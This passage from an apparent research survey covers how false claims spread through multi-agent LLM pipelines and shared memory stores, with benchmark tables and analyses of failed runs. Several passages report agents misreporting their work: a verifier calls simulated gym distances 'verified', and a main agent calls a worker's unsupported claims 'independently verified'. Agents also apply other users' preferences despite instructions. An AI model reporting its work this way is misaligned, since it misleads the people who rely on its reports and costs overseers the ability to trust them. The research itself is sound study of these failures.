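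Jamshidi and colleagues have no separate category for a false claim that an agent mentions but rejects. Its absence could make their scores too high at later stages, where agents have earlier drafts to criticise, so it wouldn't explain the fall in scores they found.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, the number-matching program can't distinguish "costs were $71.2 billion" from "the earlier figure of $71.2 billion was wrong". This probably has little effect on the results without checks, since later stages received no information showing that the figure was wrong. With boundary checks, they received a note identifying the wrong value and may have repeated that value while correcting it. If so, fewer than 16.2% of the altered figures survived as errors, and some of the 70.2% still present after the first check already appeared in corrections.

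## Experiments on stores that agents read and write back to

Agents can read entries from a long-term store and write their conclusions back to it over many runs, whereas some pools last for only one run. One mistake in a long-term store can therefore lead to several entries that seem to support each other.

Suppose an agent mistakenly saves the note "The founder of Tarn Optics is Martin Hale, the architect." A second agent reads the note while writing a report and saves "Architect Martin Hale founded Tarn Optics." A third reads both and saves a company profile that repeats the claim. A fourth agent then finds three entries that agree, each with a different author and wording. If the three authors had searched separately, each with an independent 10% chance of making this mistake, all three would be wrong in only 0.1% of cases. Because the later two copied the first, all three are wrong in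 10% of cases. If someone later adds the correct founder, the store will contain three wrong entries and one right one.

In the write-back loop, one agent's false entry can lead later agents to add more false entries, even if they accurately report what they read.

### What shared experience adds

People build such stores so that agents don't have to learn the same thing twice. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* with ShareMem, a system that gives each user a separate agent. Each agent has two private collections, one for its user's preferences and one for its experiences, which are reusable notes on how to do a task. A shared store holds experiences from all users but no preferences. For each task, the agent retrieves up to five experiences in total from its own collection and the shared store.

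The researchers compared this with agents that had the same private memory but no shared store, using three benchmarks. Mind2Web tests navigation on recorded web pages, VitaBench 2.0 covers personal services such as deliveries and travel, and MemoryCode tests whether an agent follows a user's coding rules over many sessions. Each cell in the table gives the score with private memory alone, then with sharing.

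| | Qwen 3.6 27B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, correct steps (%) | 43.1 → 47.2 | 44.2 → 48.0 | 40.7 → 43.1 | 45.3 → 47.6 |
| VitaBench 2.0, completed subtasks (%) | 26.9 → 29.1 | 22.6 → 25.0 | 18.3 → 19.7 | 21.9 → 23.1 |
| MemoryCode, score out of 100 | 66.4 → 69.3 | 78.4 → 78.5 | 56.2 → 57.6 | 68.1 → 69.0 |

Sharing raised all 12 scores, but these tests mostly excluded the write-back loop. On Mind2Web and MemoryCode, the researchers built the stores from earlier material and froze them before testing. On VitaBench, agents wrote back to the store, but only after a subtask had earned full marks from the benchmark's grader, a kind of check that few real systems have.

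The gain from sharing also shrank as agents had more relevant experience of their own. In the main Mind2Web test, no agent had private experience of the websites in its test tasks, and sharing raised Qwen's score by 4.1 points. When about half of the tasks had relevant private experience, the gain fell to 1.3 points. When nearly all did, sharing lowered the score by 0.1 points.

The quality of the source mattered even more. The Mind2Web experiences came from human demonstrations, whereas a store in use collects an agent's own attempts, including its mistakes. When Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with recordings of such attempts, Qwen's score with sharing fell from 46.6% to 40.7%. Its score with private memory fell only from 41.9% to 40.4%, so the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3.

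### Editing entries before sharing them

ShareMem updates its shared store in two LLM steps. The first compares a new session with up to five similar private experiences, and adds, rewrites or removes entries in the private collection. The second receives only these edits, compares them with the shared entries and decides how to change the shared store.

Hu and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods on MemoryCode, using Qwen. In direct writing, the second step worked from the raw sessions instead of the private edits. In append-only writing, the system added every new experience and never revised or removed any.

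| | Edited before sharing | Direct writing | Append-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 69.3 | 65.6 | 65.7 |
| Shared entries in the three test sets | 40, 17 and 1 | 67, 79 and 82 | 462, 467 and 493 |

Editing first also roughly halved the number of tokens needed to build the memory. In one test set, it reduced the shared store to a single entry, and the agents still scored 71.7, compared with 65.7 with 82 entries and 68.6 with 493. The benefit may therefore come less from the store's contents than from keeping near-duplicates out of the five slots for retrieved experiences. Append-only stores had seven to nine entries for every group of similarly worded ones. However, the append-only test didn't isolate the effect of editing, because its extraction step also couldn't see the existing entries.

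Another variant let agents read other users' preferences. Each preference was labeled with its owner's name, and the prompt told agents not to let it override their own user's requirements. As in the earlier experiments on messages between stages, labeling the text didn't reliably stop models from using it. A model judge confirmed that agents had applied other users' preferences in 3.5% of the failed VitaBench subtasks where they had seen such preferences, and in 3.4% of the failed MemoryCode tasks. For Gemma on MemoryCode, the figure was 10.7%.

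### Deciding which claims to admit

The ShareMem tests measure agents' task performance but don't track individual false claims through the store. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks them with the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. In its live version, six agents share a store for six rounds, and the program logs every read and write.

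1. The program gives some agents short source documents, each with a type such as "web text" or "register document".
2. Each agent reads its documents and the beliefs already in the store. It then proposes one-sentence claims and lists the sources and beliefs they rest on.
3. An admission policy decides what to do with each claim. It can admit the claim, ask for more evidence, keep it private or abstain. Only admitted claims enter the store, where every agent can read them from the next round.
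4. After the last round, another copy of the model, called the consumer, answers a question from the store alone.

The facts are invented, so the researchers know which claims are true and which sources copied others. In one scenario, two web pages name different people as the new head of a county board, and two rounds later a register document confirms one of them.

The team ran 100 configurations of sources with each of four models and eight admission policies.

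- **Private only** admits nothing, and **share-all** admits everything.
- **Majority vote** admits a claim if at least one cited source supports it and nothing in view contradicts it.
- **Independence vote** merges near-identical texts and then requires two separate supporting sources. Two related rules, DEPEN and "review all correlated", made the same decisions with three of the four models.
- **LLM judge** asks the agents' own model to decide.
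- **Source-type gate** admits a claim if a recent source of an authoritative type supports it and nothing contradicts it.

Each cell below gives the percentage of false claims admitted, then the percentage of true claims admitted.

| Policy | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-all | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Majority vote | 100 / 96.4 | 64.9 / 45.9 | 10.8 / 10.0 | 67.2 / 52.9 |
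| LLM judge | 100 / 100 | 98.8 / 97.5 | 32.5 / 32.3 | 47.3 / 43.5 |
| Independence vote | 30.6 / 12.7 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 25.0 / 10.8 |
| Source-type gate | 16.1 / 48.1 | 14.5 / 46.3 | 13.7 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 34.8 |

Only the source-type gate admitted a clearly larger share of true claims than of false ones, and it did not do so with Llama. With Qwen and Gemma, the LLM judges admitted almost every claim. With the other two models, they rejected more claims, but rejected true and false ones at about the same rate.

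Refusing most false claims doesn't necessarily prevent most wrong answers. Majority vote refused 89% of Llama's false claims, but the consumer still gave the false answer in 45% of configurations, compared with 47% under share-all. Most of the refused claims were repeats, because Llama's agents restated the same false claims many times, and one admitted copy was enough to mislead the consumer.

The next table shows the range of results across the four models. It gives right answers as a percentage of the scenarios that contained a true value.

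| Policy | False answers (%) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share-all | 32–47 | 65–77 |
| Majority vote | 34–45 | 62–77 |
| LLM judge | 19–45 | 40–78 |
| Independence vote | 11–18 | 17 |
| Source-type gate | 6–9 | 58–65 |

### What a false entry does to its reader

When the store held one false belief and no true one, the consumer asserted the false value in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The prompt called the store a memory of "vetted beliefs" and told the consumer to use nothing else, so repeating the entry was the correct way to follow the instructions. The result still shows that once a false belief is admitted to the store, nothing later will catch it if the consumer has no other source.

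When a true belief was stored beside the false one, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, though many others gave both. Including those, the false value appeared in 60% of Qwen's answers, 43% of Gemma's, 33% of Llama's and 16% of Claude's. The true belief protected less as false entries accumulated. With three or more false entries beside a true one, 42% of answers gave only the false value, although this figure is based on 24 cases. All of these cases also come from scenarios in which an authoritative document later confirmed the truth, so a true entry without that confirmation might protect less.

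### Why removing duplicates blocks true claims

The independence vote, a defence against the write-back loop that tries to count original sources instead of entries, admitted a smaller share of true claims than of false ones. In the 60 basic configurations it admitted nothing, because it never counted two separate sources for any claim.

To see why, Li and colleagues gave one agent two sources for the same claim and varied the truth of the claim and the origin of the second source. They also tested an "oracle" version of the independence vote, which had exact information about which sources were copies. Each cell shows the percentage of configurations in which the claim entered the store, first for false claims and then for true ones.

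| Second source | Independence vote | Oracle | Source-type gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Reworded copy | 72 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Independent source, typed as a register document | 90 / 100 | 95 / 90 | 95 / 100 |

A rule that requires two independent sources can't distinguish a true claim from a false one when each has only one source and a copy of it, so it rejects both. In the Tarn Optics example, the company's history page might be the only page that describes the founder correctly. An independence vote would keep that description out of the store until somebody found a second source.

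The ordinary independence vote also missed reworded copies, because their wording was too different for its similarity test. Language models reword text all the time, so this failure is probably common in real write-back loops. The oracle caught these copies, but it still admitted a false claim in 95% of configurations when two independent sources both made it. Knowing where claims came from shows how many sources there are, but those sources can be wrong for the same reason. For example, two websites could each confuse the architect with the physicist.

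The source-type gate avoids some of these problems by ignoring how many sources agree, but it relies entirely on the labels. The consumer never gave the false answer when a reworded false copy was labelled "web text", but gave it 70% of the time when the same copy was labelled "register document". In scenarios with no authoritative source, the gate blocked everything and the consumer never got the right answer. The program assigned the labels in the benchmark, but an agent might have to assign them in a real store, and even a genuine register can contain mistakes.

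Two existing tools did little to keep false claims out of the store. Mem0, which merges overlapping memories, absorbed 86% of Llama's admitted claims into existing entries, but false beliefs remained in 60% of configurations with Mem0 and 63% without it. A-MemGuard, which checks each claim for consistency with its sources and nearby beliefs, refused between 0% and 18% of false claims. Most passed because they came with source text that supported them.

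### How much the loop itself contributed

Li and colleagues also ran share-all on the 60 basic configurations with agents that could write to the store but not read it. The consumer could still read it.

| | Claude, loop on | Claude, loop off | Qwen, loop on | Qwen, loop off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per configuration | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims written, total | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
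| Consumer gave the false answer (%) | 27 | 23 | 30 | 25 |

When Claude's agents couldn't read the store, three quarters of their proposed entries disappeared, but almost all of the false ones remained. The false claims came from the source documents. Reading the store and writing back to it mainly added statements about beliefs already there.

The loop could still be harmful. Share-all admits every claim, so extra agreement can't help a false one get in. Extra agreement could help a false claim under a policy that counts supporters, but the researchers didn't test such a policy with the loop off. The experiment also ran for only six rounds, which is short for a store. None of the policies ever withdrew an entry, so all 1,695 false beliefs they admitted stayed in place, and the benchmark can't show how well a store recovers from false entries.

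A system could try to track the loop by asking agents which entries they relied on, but lineage that depends on agents' own reports will have gaps. The prompt in this experiment included that request, and Qwen's agents named no shared belief in any of their 78 claims.

### One agent reading its own answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran the loop for much longer and without outside sources. Their system is narrower than a shared pool because a single agent writes all the entries, on one topic. The agent answers the same question about an invented company 150 times. The store usually starts with ten records, nine of which give a figure with one wrong digit. At each step, the program picks eight records at random, the model answers from them, and the program adds the answer to the store without deleting anything.

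The copy function, γ(φ), describes the model's behaviour as the probability that it gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the retrieved records are false. If six of the eight records are false, φ is 0.75. The function was measured from the runs by counting how often the model answered falsely at each value of φ.

Suppose the store has *n* records and a share *f* of them are false. Let γ̄(*f*) be the copy function averaged over the samples that such a store produces. The next record is then false with probability γ̄(*f*), and the expected false share after adding it is (*nf* + γ̄(*f*))/(*n* + 1). The expected change is

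(γ̄(*f*) − *f*)/(*n* + 1).

The share of false records in the store tends to fall when the model gives false answers at a rate below that share. For example, if nine of ten records are false and the average copy probability is 0.7, adding one answer would lower the expected share from 0.900 to about 0.882. Four of the five models in the main test initially copied at less than the break-even rate, but most of their runs still ended with mostly false records.

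### Why runs end mostly true or mostly false

Of 220 runs that started with nine false records out of ten, 173 ended with at least 51% false records, 39 with at most 31%, and only 8 in between. The average share of false records at the end was 79%, but only 18 runs came within ten points of it.

The split comes from feedback, because the more false records a model retrieves, the more likely it is to add another. A few early answers, true or false, shift the next sample in the same direction, which makes another answer of that kind more likely. When Chen and colleagues simulated a reader with a fixed 30% chance of a false answer, whatever it retrieved, 113 of 300 runs finished between 35% and 50% false. That middle range emptied only when the reader's chance of repeating a false answer depended on what it retrieved.

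Two runs with Gemma 3 27B show how early this can happen. In both, seven of the first eight records were false. In one run, the model answered with the true figure, went on to do so 148 times out of 150, and finished with 7% of records false. In the other, it answered with the false figure, never gave the true one, and finished with 99% of records false.

A "mostly true" result doesn't mean that the model recognised the truth, because the company is fictional and the model couldn't have learned the right figure in training. Gemma's results suggest that a lone record of either kind can take over. A single true record out of ten ended up in the majority in about 32% of runs, and a single false record did so in 50%. The experiment measures how copying spreads a claim and provides little evidence about how well models correct errors.

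Simulations that replaced the model with the copy function alone came close to the observed results. When the researchers measured the function on half of the topics and used it to predict the rate of mostly false runs on the other half, the prediction was off by seven or eight percentage points on average. When they measured it on only three topics, the prediction was off by about 28 points. The researchers also tried and failed to derive the variation in results from the size of the initial store. Their formula predicted that starting with 80 records instead of 10 would cut the variation by a factor of 2.83, but the variation fell by a factor of 1.07.

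Stronger models also ended with mostly false stores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. The team had predicted this would happen in fewer than half of the runs overall.

Prior knowledge made models less likely to repeat false records. When every retrieved record about 36 real capital cities was false, models gave false answers 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. The rate was 100% for the invented company in the main experiment, which therefore overstates how readily models copy errors about things they know. It may be a fair guide for obscure facts, such as who founded a small company.

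When the share of false records, *f*, is small, a sample of eight contains a false record with probability of about 8*f*. If the model repeats that record with probability *p*, its next answer is false with probability of about 8*fp*. This is more than *f* when *p* exceeds one in eight, so the false claim spreads above that threshold. The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs on the real capitals.

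### Early grounding, a consistency check and source marks

Grounding means adding a record that is known to be true. Chen and colleagues replaced 15 of the 150 answers with such records and varied only their arrival times. Each percentage comes from 15 runs.

| When the true records arrived | Runs that ended mostly false (%) |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20 |
| Spread evenly | 33 |
| At the end | 40 |
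| Never | 47 |

Early grounding lowers the false share more than late grounding, because adding a true record to a store of *n* records multiplies that share by *n*/(*n* + 1). Fifteen true records added to the first ten multiply it by 10/25, from 90% to 36%. Added after 145 records, the same fifteen multiply it by only 145/160, or about 0.91. By then the model has also read and copied the false figure many times. A larger test, with 220 runs for each arrangement and between 45 and 120 true records, found the same ranking of arrangements at every budget but smaller differences between them, so the ranking is better established than the percentages in the table.

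A consistency check did harm when the store started out mostly false. The check admitted an answer only if that answer agreed with the majority of the records retrieved for that step. When one record in ten was false at the start, the check helped or made no difference for all five models. When nine in ten were false, it made the result worse for all five. In a repeat with three models, stores without the check ended 73%, 75% and 93% false, while those with it all ended more than 99% false. Once most records are false, such a check rejects correct answers and admits false ones. Deployed checks often rely on more than agreement, so they may not fail in the same way.

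Marking each record with its source had no consistent effect. The team expected marks to reduce the number of stores with mostly false records, but they did so for only two of the five models. The copy probability fell from 0.80 to 0.22 in one model and rose from 0.31 to 0.58 in another. Marks helped only when they correlated with whether the records were true. A note that an agent wrote a record gives little information about whether the record is true when that agent's records can be right or wrong.

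### What changes with a realistic search

Random retrieval is the experiment's most important simplification, since real stores usually retrieve entries that resemble the question. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of retrieval with two models. Switching to it from random retrieval cut the share of runs ending mostly false from 53% to 3% when one record in ten was false at the start, but raised it from 93% to 100% when nine in ten were false.

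The similarity search kept returning the same eight records, so the agent rarely read what it had just written, and the store's mix of true and false records stayed close to its starting point. Random retrieval therefore overstates the danger to a store that begins mostly true and slightly understates it for one that begins mostly false. The search also couldn't favour the true figure over the false one, because the question contains neither. Where false entries differ from true ones in more than a digit, a search might separate them better or worse.

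A store that deletes nothing also keeps its true entries, so agents can still retrieve them. In stores that were 90% false, a single retrieval led to the right answer 13–23% of the time, depending on the model. For 63–75% of questions, at least one of eight separate retrievals did so. The system would still need an outside source to identify which of the eight answers were correct.

### Saving everything or only what worked

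An earlier study, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of filling a store. It tested three agents that save completed tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on a network. All three used GPT-4o mini and private stores, so nothing passed between agents.

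| What the agent saved | EHRAgent, accuracy (%) | AgentDriver, success (%) | CIC-IoT, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| What an LLM judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| What matched the right answer closely enough | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and the difference was clear for two of them. The researchers attribute this to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, whether or not that output was good. To test whether stored mistakes were responsible, they gave AgentDriver the same retrieved examples but replaced its own paths with the correct ones. The gap between this error-free version and the normal one widened over time when the agent saved everything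 or let the LLM judge what to save, but not when it used the strict filter.

Deleting records that had led to poor results raised EHRAgent's accuracy further, from 38.9% to 42.7%, when the strict filter judged the results. When the LLM judged results instead, deletion lowered the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Later work supports the warning against saving everything, though none of the three 2026 studies repeats the experiment. The append-only store did worse than the edited one on all three of Hu and colleagues' test sets. The copy function also describes behavior close to experience-following, since in both the model's output follows the records it retrieves.

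The benefit of selective saving is harder to achieve in real systems. Xiong and colleagues call their strict filter "human evaluation", but they simulated it by comparing each output with the known answer. The LLM judges in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark had no answer key, and they either admitted nearly everything or rejected true and false claims alike. A consistency check can also entrench an error.

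Strict filters can also leave a new store nearly empty. Hu and colleagues started Qwen's agents with no experience and saved an attempt only if enough of its steps were correct. When the agents shared memory, raising the requirement from 50% of steps to 99.9% cut saved attempts from 192 to 34. Their score rose from 37.9% to a peak of 39.0% at the 90% requirement, then fell to 37.8%. With private memory alone, the score fell from 37.3% to 34.7%. Xiong and colleagues' agents began with 100 to 180 examples, so a strict filter was less likely to leave them with nothing useful to retrieve.

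## Where errors enter and how far they travel in recorded runs

Researchers who plant an error choose its wording and position. Agents' own mistakes may enter elsewhere and look more plausible, so several studies from 2026 use the logs of finished runs to trace mistakes back to their source. Because nobody reruns the system without the mistake, any claim about what caused a failure depends on how someone read the log.

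### Ninety-five failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs came from CaptainAgent (59), in which a manager assembles a team of experts for each question, and Magentic-One (29), in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code.

The annotator filled in a record of 38 fields for each run. The most important ones cover:

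- **origin**, the step where the error entered and the kind of mistake it was
- **propagation**, the points where agents reused the wrong state, such as a faulty plan or a false belief about a web page
- **symptom**, the step that produced the failing output or ended the run
- **evidence**, anything before the symptom that contradicted the error, and what agents did with it
- **detection and response**, meaning who flagged a problem, what the system did next, and whether this removed the wrong state

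Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 40 of the failures, fabrications started 25, and misread or dropped observations started 10. In the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, or about the second step of nine. The symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, after another 67% of the run. If stages read the full history, an error that enters this early would be in the prompt of most later stages.

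Agents often had what they needed to notice the mistake.

| | Runs |
|---|---|
| All failed runs | 95 |
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 (72%) |
| An agent had this evidence in its input but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on the evidence | 7 |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 29 (31%) |
| The system responded, usually with a new plan or a retry | 34 |
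| The response removed the wrong state | 0 |

Agents ignored the evidence, or noted it and continued anyway, in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In one of those 60, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Similarly, DeepSeek cited the right facts about two directors but then gave its teammate's wrong answer.

Responses typically changed the agent's next action but not the belief behind it. An agent stuck in a loop would make a new plan, then return to a slightly different version of the loop. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, but none removed all of it.

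That zero follows almost entirely from how the researchers chose the runs and errors. The record traces the earliest error whose consequences reach the failure, which excludes any error the agents fully repaired. A run in which they repaired every error would probably have succeeded, so it wouldn't be in the sample. The finding helps explain how repairs fail, but it can't show how often they work. Choosing the earliest error also moves the median origin towards the start, because 34 runs had a second, independent fault.

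Sixteen of the 29 Magentic-One runs also ended before the agents had finished, and the surrounding program printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced these endings to a content filter that had stopped the orchestrator. Some of those agents might have corrected themselves with more time.

### Misread observations and fabrications

Misread observations travelled a median of 8.5 steps before the symptom appeared, compared with 5 for fabrications. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that agents usually accepted a fabricated fact and passed it on as a result within a few turns. The difference is plausible because an invented lookup result often takes the form of the requested answer, while a misread page may first feed into a plan or another search.

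Run length could explain the difference just as well. CaptainAgent runs were short, with a median of 5 steps between origin and symptom, compared with 18 for Magentic-One. About 23 of the 25 fabrications came from CaptainAgent, so the median of 5 for fabrications is what one would expect from that system. The ten misread observations are too few for a useful comparison within each system.

### An LLM as the annotator

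Claude did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run in full. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not measure how well human annotators would agree with it, but they did compare the error origins Claude identified with existing human labels for 88 runs. Those labels mark the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure.

| Claude's origin compared with the human label | Runs |
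|---|---|
| Same step | 40 |
| Earlier, by a median of 3 steps | 37 |
| Later | 11 |

An origin earlier than the step a person labeled can still be consistent with that label. A plan may contain a wrong assumption several steps before an agent acts on it, and a person may reasonably call the action decisive. The researchers checked by hand the 11 cases where the origin came later than the label. In most of them, the label pointed to a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure.

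Other research suggests caution about the exact steps where errors were located. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six frontier models could find the first mistake in runs that people had already labelled. The best result was 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use. Claude may have done better in the 95-run study because it had a detailed protocol and mostly shorter runs. Still, the finding that errors tend to enter early is more reliable than the origin or kind assigned to any single mistake. The researchers expect a human check to change some of the assigned kinds.

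### Research runs that include successes

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers successful runs as well as failed ones. The researchers ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent frameworks on 465 research questions, which gave 2,790 runs. They then divided each log into spans, which are stretches of work with one local goal, such as finding candidates or checking a source. A span differs from a stage because it ends when the goal changes, not when one agent hands over to another.

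Two LLMs flagged possible errors in each run, and two human experts checked them against the log. A span counted as an error if it introduced, relied on, amplified or finalised a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent recovered from didn't count.

Annotators marked at least one error span in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones, so roughly 500 correct answers came from runs with a marked error. They left out mistakes that the agent recovered from, so most of these answers were correct despite an error that was never fixed, and the count doesn't measure how often agents repair errors.

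The share of error spans was 2.9% for retrieval, 60.5% for decisions between candidates and 51.8% for writing the final answer. A span also counts as an error when it relies on an earlier error, so these rates reflect where agents use false claims as well as where the claims enter. For example, a final answer that repeats a wrong name from the first search adds to the rate for final answers. In failed runs, the first error was most often near the start or near the end.

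### The wrong snooker match

One of the published traces resembles the Tarn Optics example. The question describes a snooker match without naming it and asks for the two players' combined points. The clues include the pattern of high-scoring visits to the table, called breaks. Two other clues are that the losing player turned professional between 2010 and 2017 and that the referee became an international referee in a December. The correct answer is 1,419.

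1. The agent considered several players and events, then picked the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel. It hadn't yet checked this match against all the clues.
2. It collected frame scores and statistics for that final.
3. It called the match a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao had turned professional.
4. It spent the next three spans trying to find out when the referee, Ben Williams, had become an international referee.
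5. It found no December date, but wrote that Zhao's start in 2016 satisfied the clue about the losing player. Zhao had won.
6. It finished with the same match, although the breaks, the loser and the referee still didn't fit.

The annotators marked items 1, 3, 5 and 6 as errors. Collecting scores and researching the referee were reasonable steps, but the agent was researching the wrong match. It turned each clue into a question about that final and never went back to look for other matches that might fit. This is adoption, because the agent based its searches on an unverified candidate.

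In the Tarn Optics example, the later entries were consistent, so a reviewer had nothing to object to. Here the log contradicted itself, because the agent had the result of the final but still used the winner's career for a clue about the loser. A consistency check could have caught this at item 5, but the obvious repair, looking up Brecel's career instead, would have kept the wrong match.

LLM judges had the same difficulty. Most judges that only read the log marked the confusion between winner and loser but missed the choice of match. Across a benchmark of 1,000 runs with errors, such judges found the first error in 10–16% of cases. A method called DRIFT, which lists the agent's claims, checks the support for each and traces where the agent reused them, did better but still found it in only 20–24%.

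In another trace, the main agent accepted an unsupported claim from a worker but still answered correctly. The question asked for the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. The worker reported that Alexis Peri matched, but the log contained no searches by that worker, and several of the listed talks weren't clearly about the siege. In its final answer, the main agent described all the conditions as independently verified. A test that checked only the answer would have passed this run.

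### Faithful to a false input

The main agent in that run could point to its worker's report as support for the seven talks. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of support from support in the original sources. It tests each sentence an agent writes against the inputs that agent received, assuming for the test that those inputs are sound. If the inputs don't fully support the sentence, it is a hallucination. If they do, the next check is whether the agent passed on the citations correctly.

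The researchers applied the test to three open-source systems that write long research reports, using 20 tasks and up to ten sentences per agent for each task. The table gives the percentage of sampled outputs with a mistake of either kind.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from a single page | 3.8 | 6.4 | not tested |
| Summary of a single page | none | 0.9 | 14.9 |
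| Summary of several pages | 62.0 | none | none |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter's draft | none | 61.6 | none |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

The 62.0% for summaries of several pages is much higher than the 0.9% and 14.9% for single pages. Combining sources probably makes summarizing harder, but a commercial search service wrote AI-Q's summaries and other models wrote the rest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of pages.

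Hirsch and colleagues also report that agents deeper in the flow, which read text already processed by others, hallucinated less. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's mistakes and 31% of the orchestrator's, which works out to about 56% and 10% of all their sampled sentences. The pattern is less regular in MS-Agent. Its orchestrator had no hallucinations in the sample, but the same calculation gives about 43% for the researcher and 48% for the later reporter. The single-page summaries at the start had almost no mistakes.

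Model choice could explain much of this. AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for their orchestrators than for their researchers. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout, and hallucinations made up most of the mistakes at every stage. Hirsch and colleagues consider model strength a plausible explanation but did not test it by swapping the models.

Later stages may not write truer sentences even if they do hallucinate less. In one AI-Q run, a search summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would feed its tracking data into joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages contained this. The researcher repeated it in its notes with links to the pages. The orchestrator then put a version of it in the report with the same links, so the reader got a false statement with citations to real articles. Both agents passed the hallucination test because their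 inputs supported what they wrote.

A faithful rewording can also make a falsehood harder to spot. In another run, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling changes to a computing cluster, including commands that don't exist. The orchestrator condensed it into general advice about schedules and kept the link to the official documentation. An engineer who tried the original commands would have seen them fail, but the general advice contains no commands to try.

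The test can also count a correction as a hallucination. Suppose the pool wrongly names the architect as the founder of Tarn Optics, and a later stage writes "the physicist" because its model learned the right answer in training. Nothing in the stage's input supports that sentence, so the test would flag it.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences back from the final reports and attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator. This method probably undercounts inherited errors, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that fails the test. If a researcher cites a page that doesn't support a figure, and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator. An LLM runs the test, and its judgements matched human ones on 76% of 50 sentences.

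### Errors that successful runs corrected

A collection of failed runs leaves out the agents that corrected an early mistake and went on to succeed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. In 71% of the successful runs, or about 433, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Roughly 27% of all runs with an error therefore still succeeded.

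Rahman and colleagues found a similar share, with agents still solving the task in 30.5% of the runs where people had marked a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering but 19% in computer use, even though the software engineering agents noticed their mistakes less often. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test exposes an error that the agent missed. A research pipeline rarely gets such a signal, since no program reports an error when a stage makes a mistake like looking up the wrong Martin Hale.

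*When to Intervene?* covers 1,403 errors in computer-use and web tasks. Agents recovered from 725 of them, typically within two or three steps, but in 172 of those recoveries the log had no identifiable point at which the agent recognised the mistake. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some, which was no better than the 20.6% when they recovered from none.

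Agents can also undo a correction. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, most corrections lasted to the end of the run. But in 20 of 180 runs where the test program itself had supplied the right state, agents undid the correction. Counting failed attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol needed 21 agent calls per complete recovery, while Llama 3.3 70B needed 415.

Successful runs may differ from failed ones in how agents use feedback. Zhao and colleagues found that error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap comes from counting only responses made before the run became unrecoverable. Failed runs reached that point a median of one step after the decisive error, so their agents had much less time to respond.

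Rahman and colleagues also measured how errors cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This pattern fits self-conditioning and false premises, but hard tasks would also produce consecutive wrong steps, even if no mistake caused the next. Researchers can't separate these explanations using logs alone, but they can with an experiment that changes only the history.

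### Visibility in recorded runs

Each recorded run used one visibility rule, so we can't tell from its log what the agents would have done under another. In ten CaptainAgent runs, however, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task, and the agents who answered never saw the original. Sending them the original task might have prevented some of those failures, much as it did in the maths pipelines that lost the problem.

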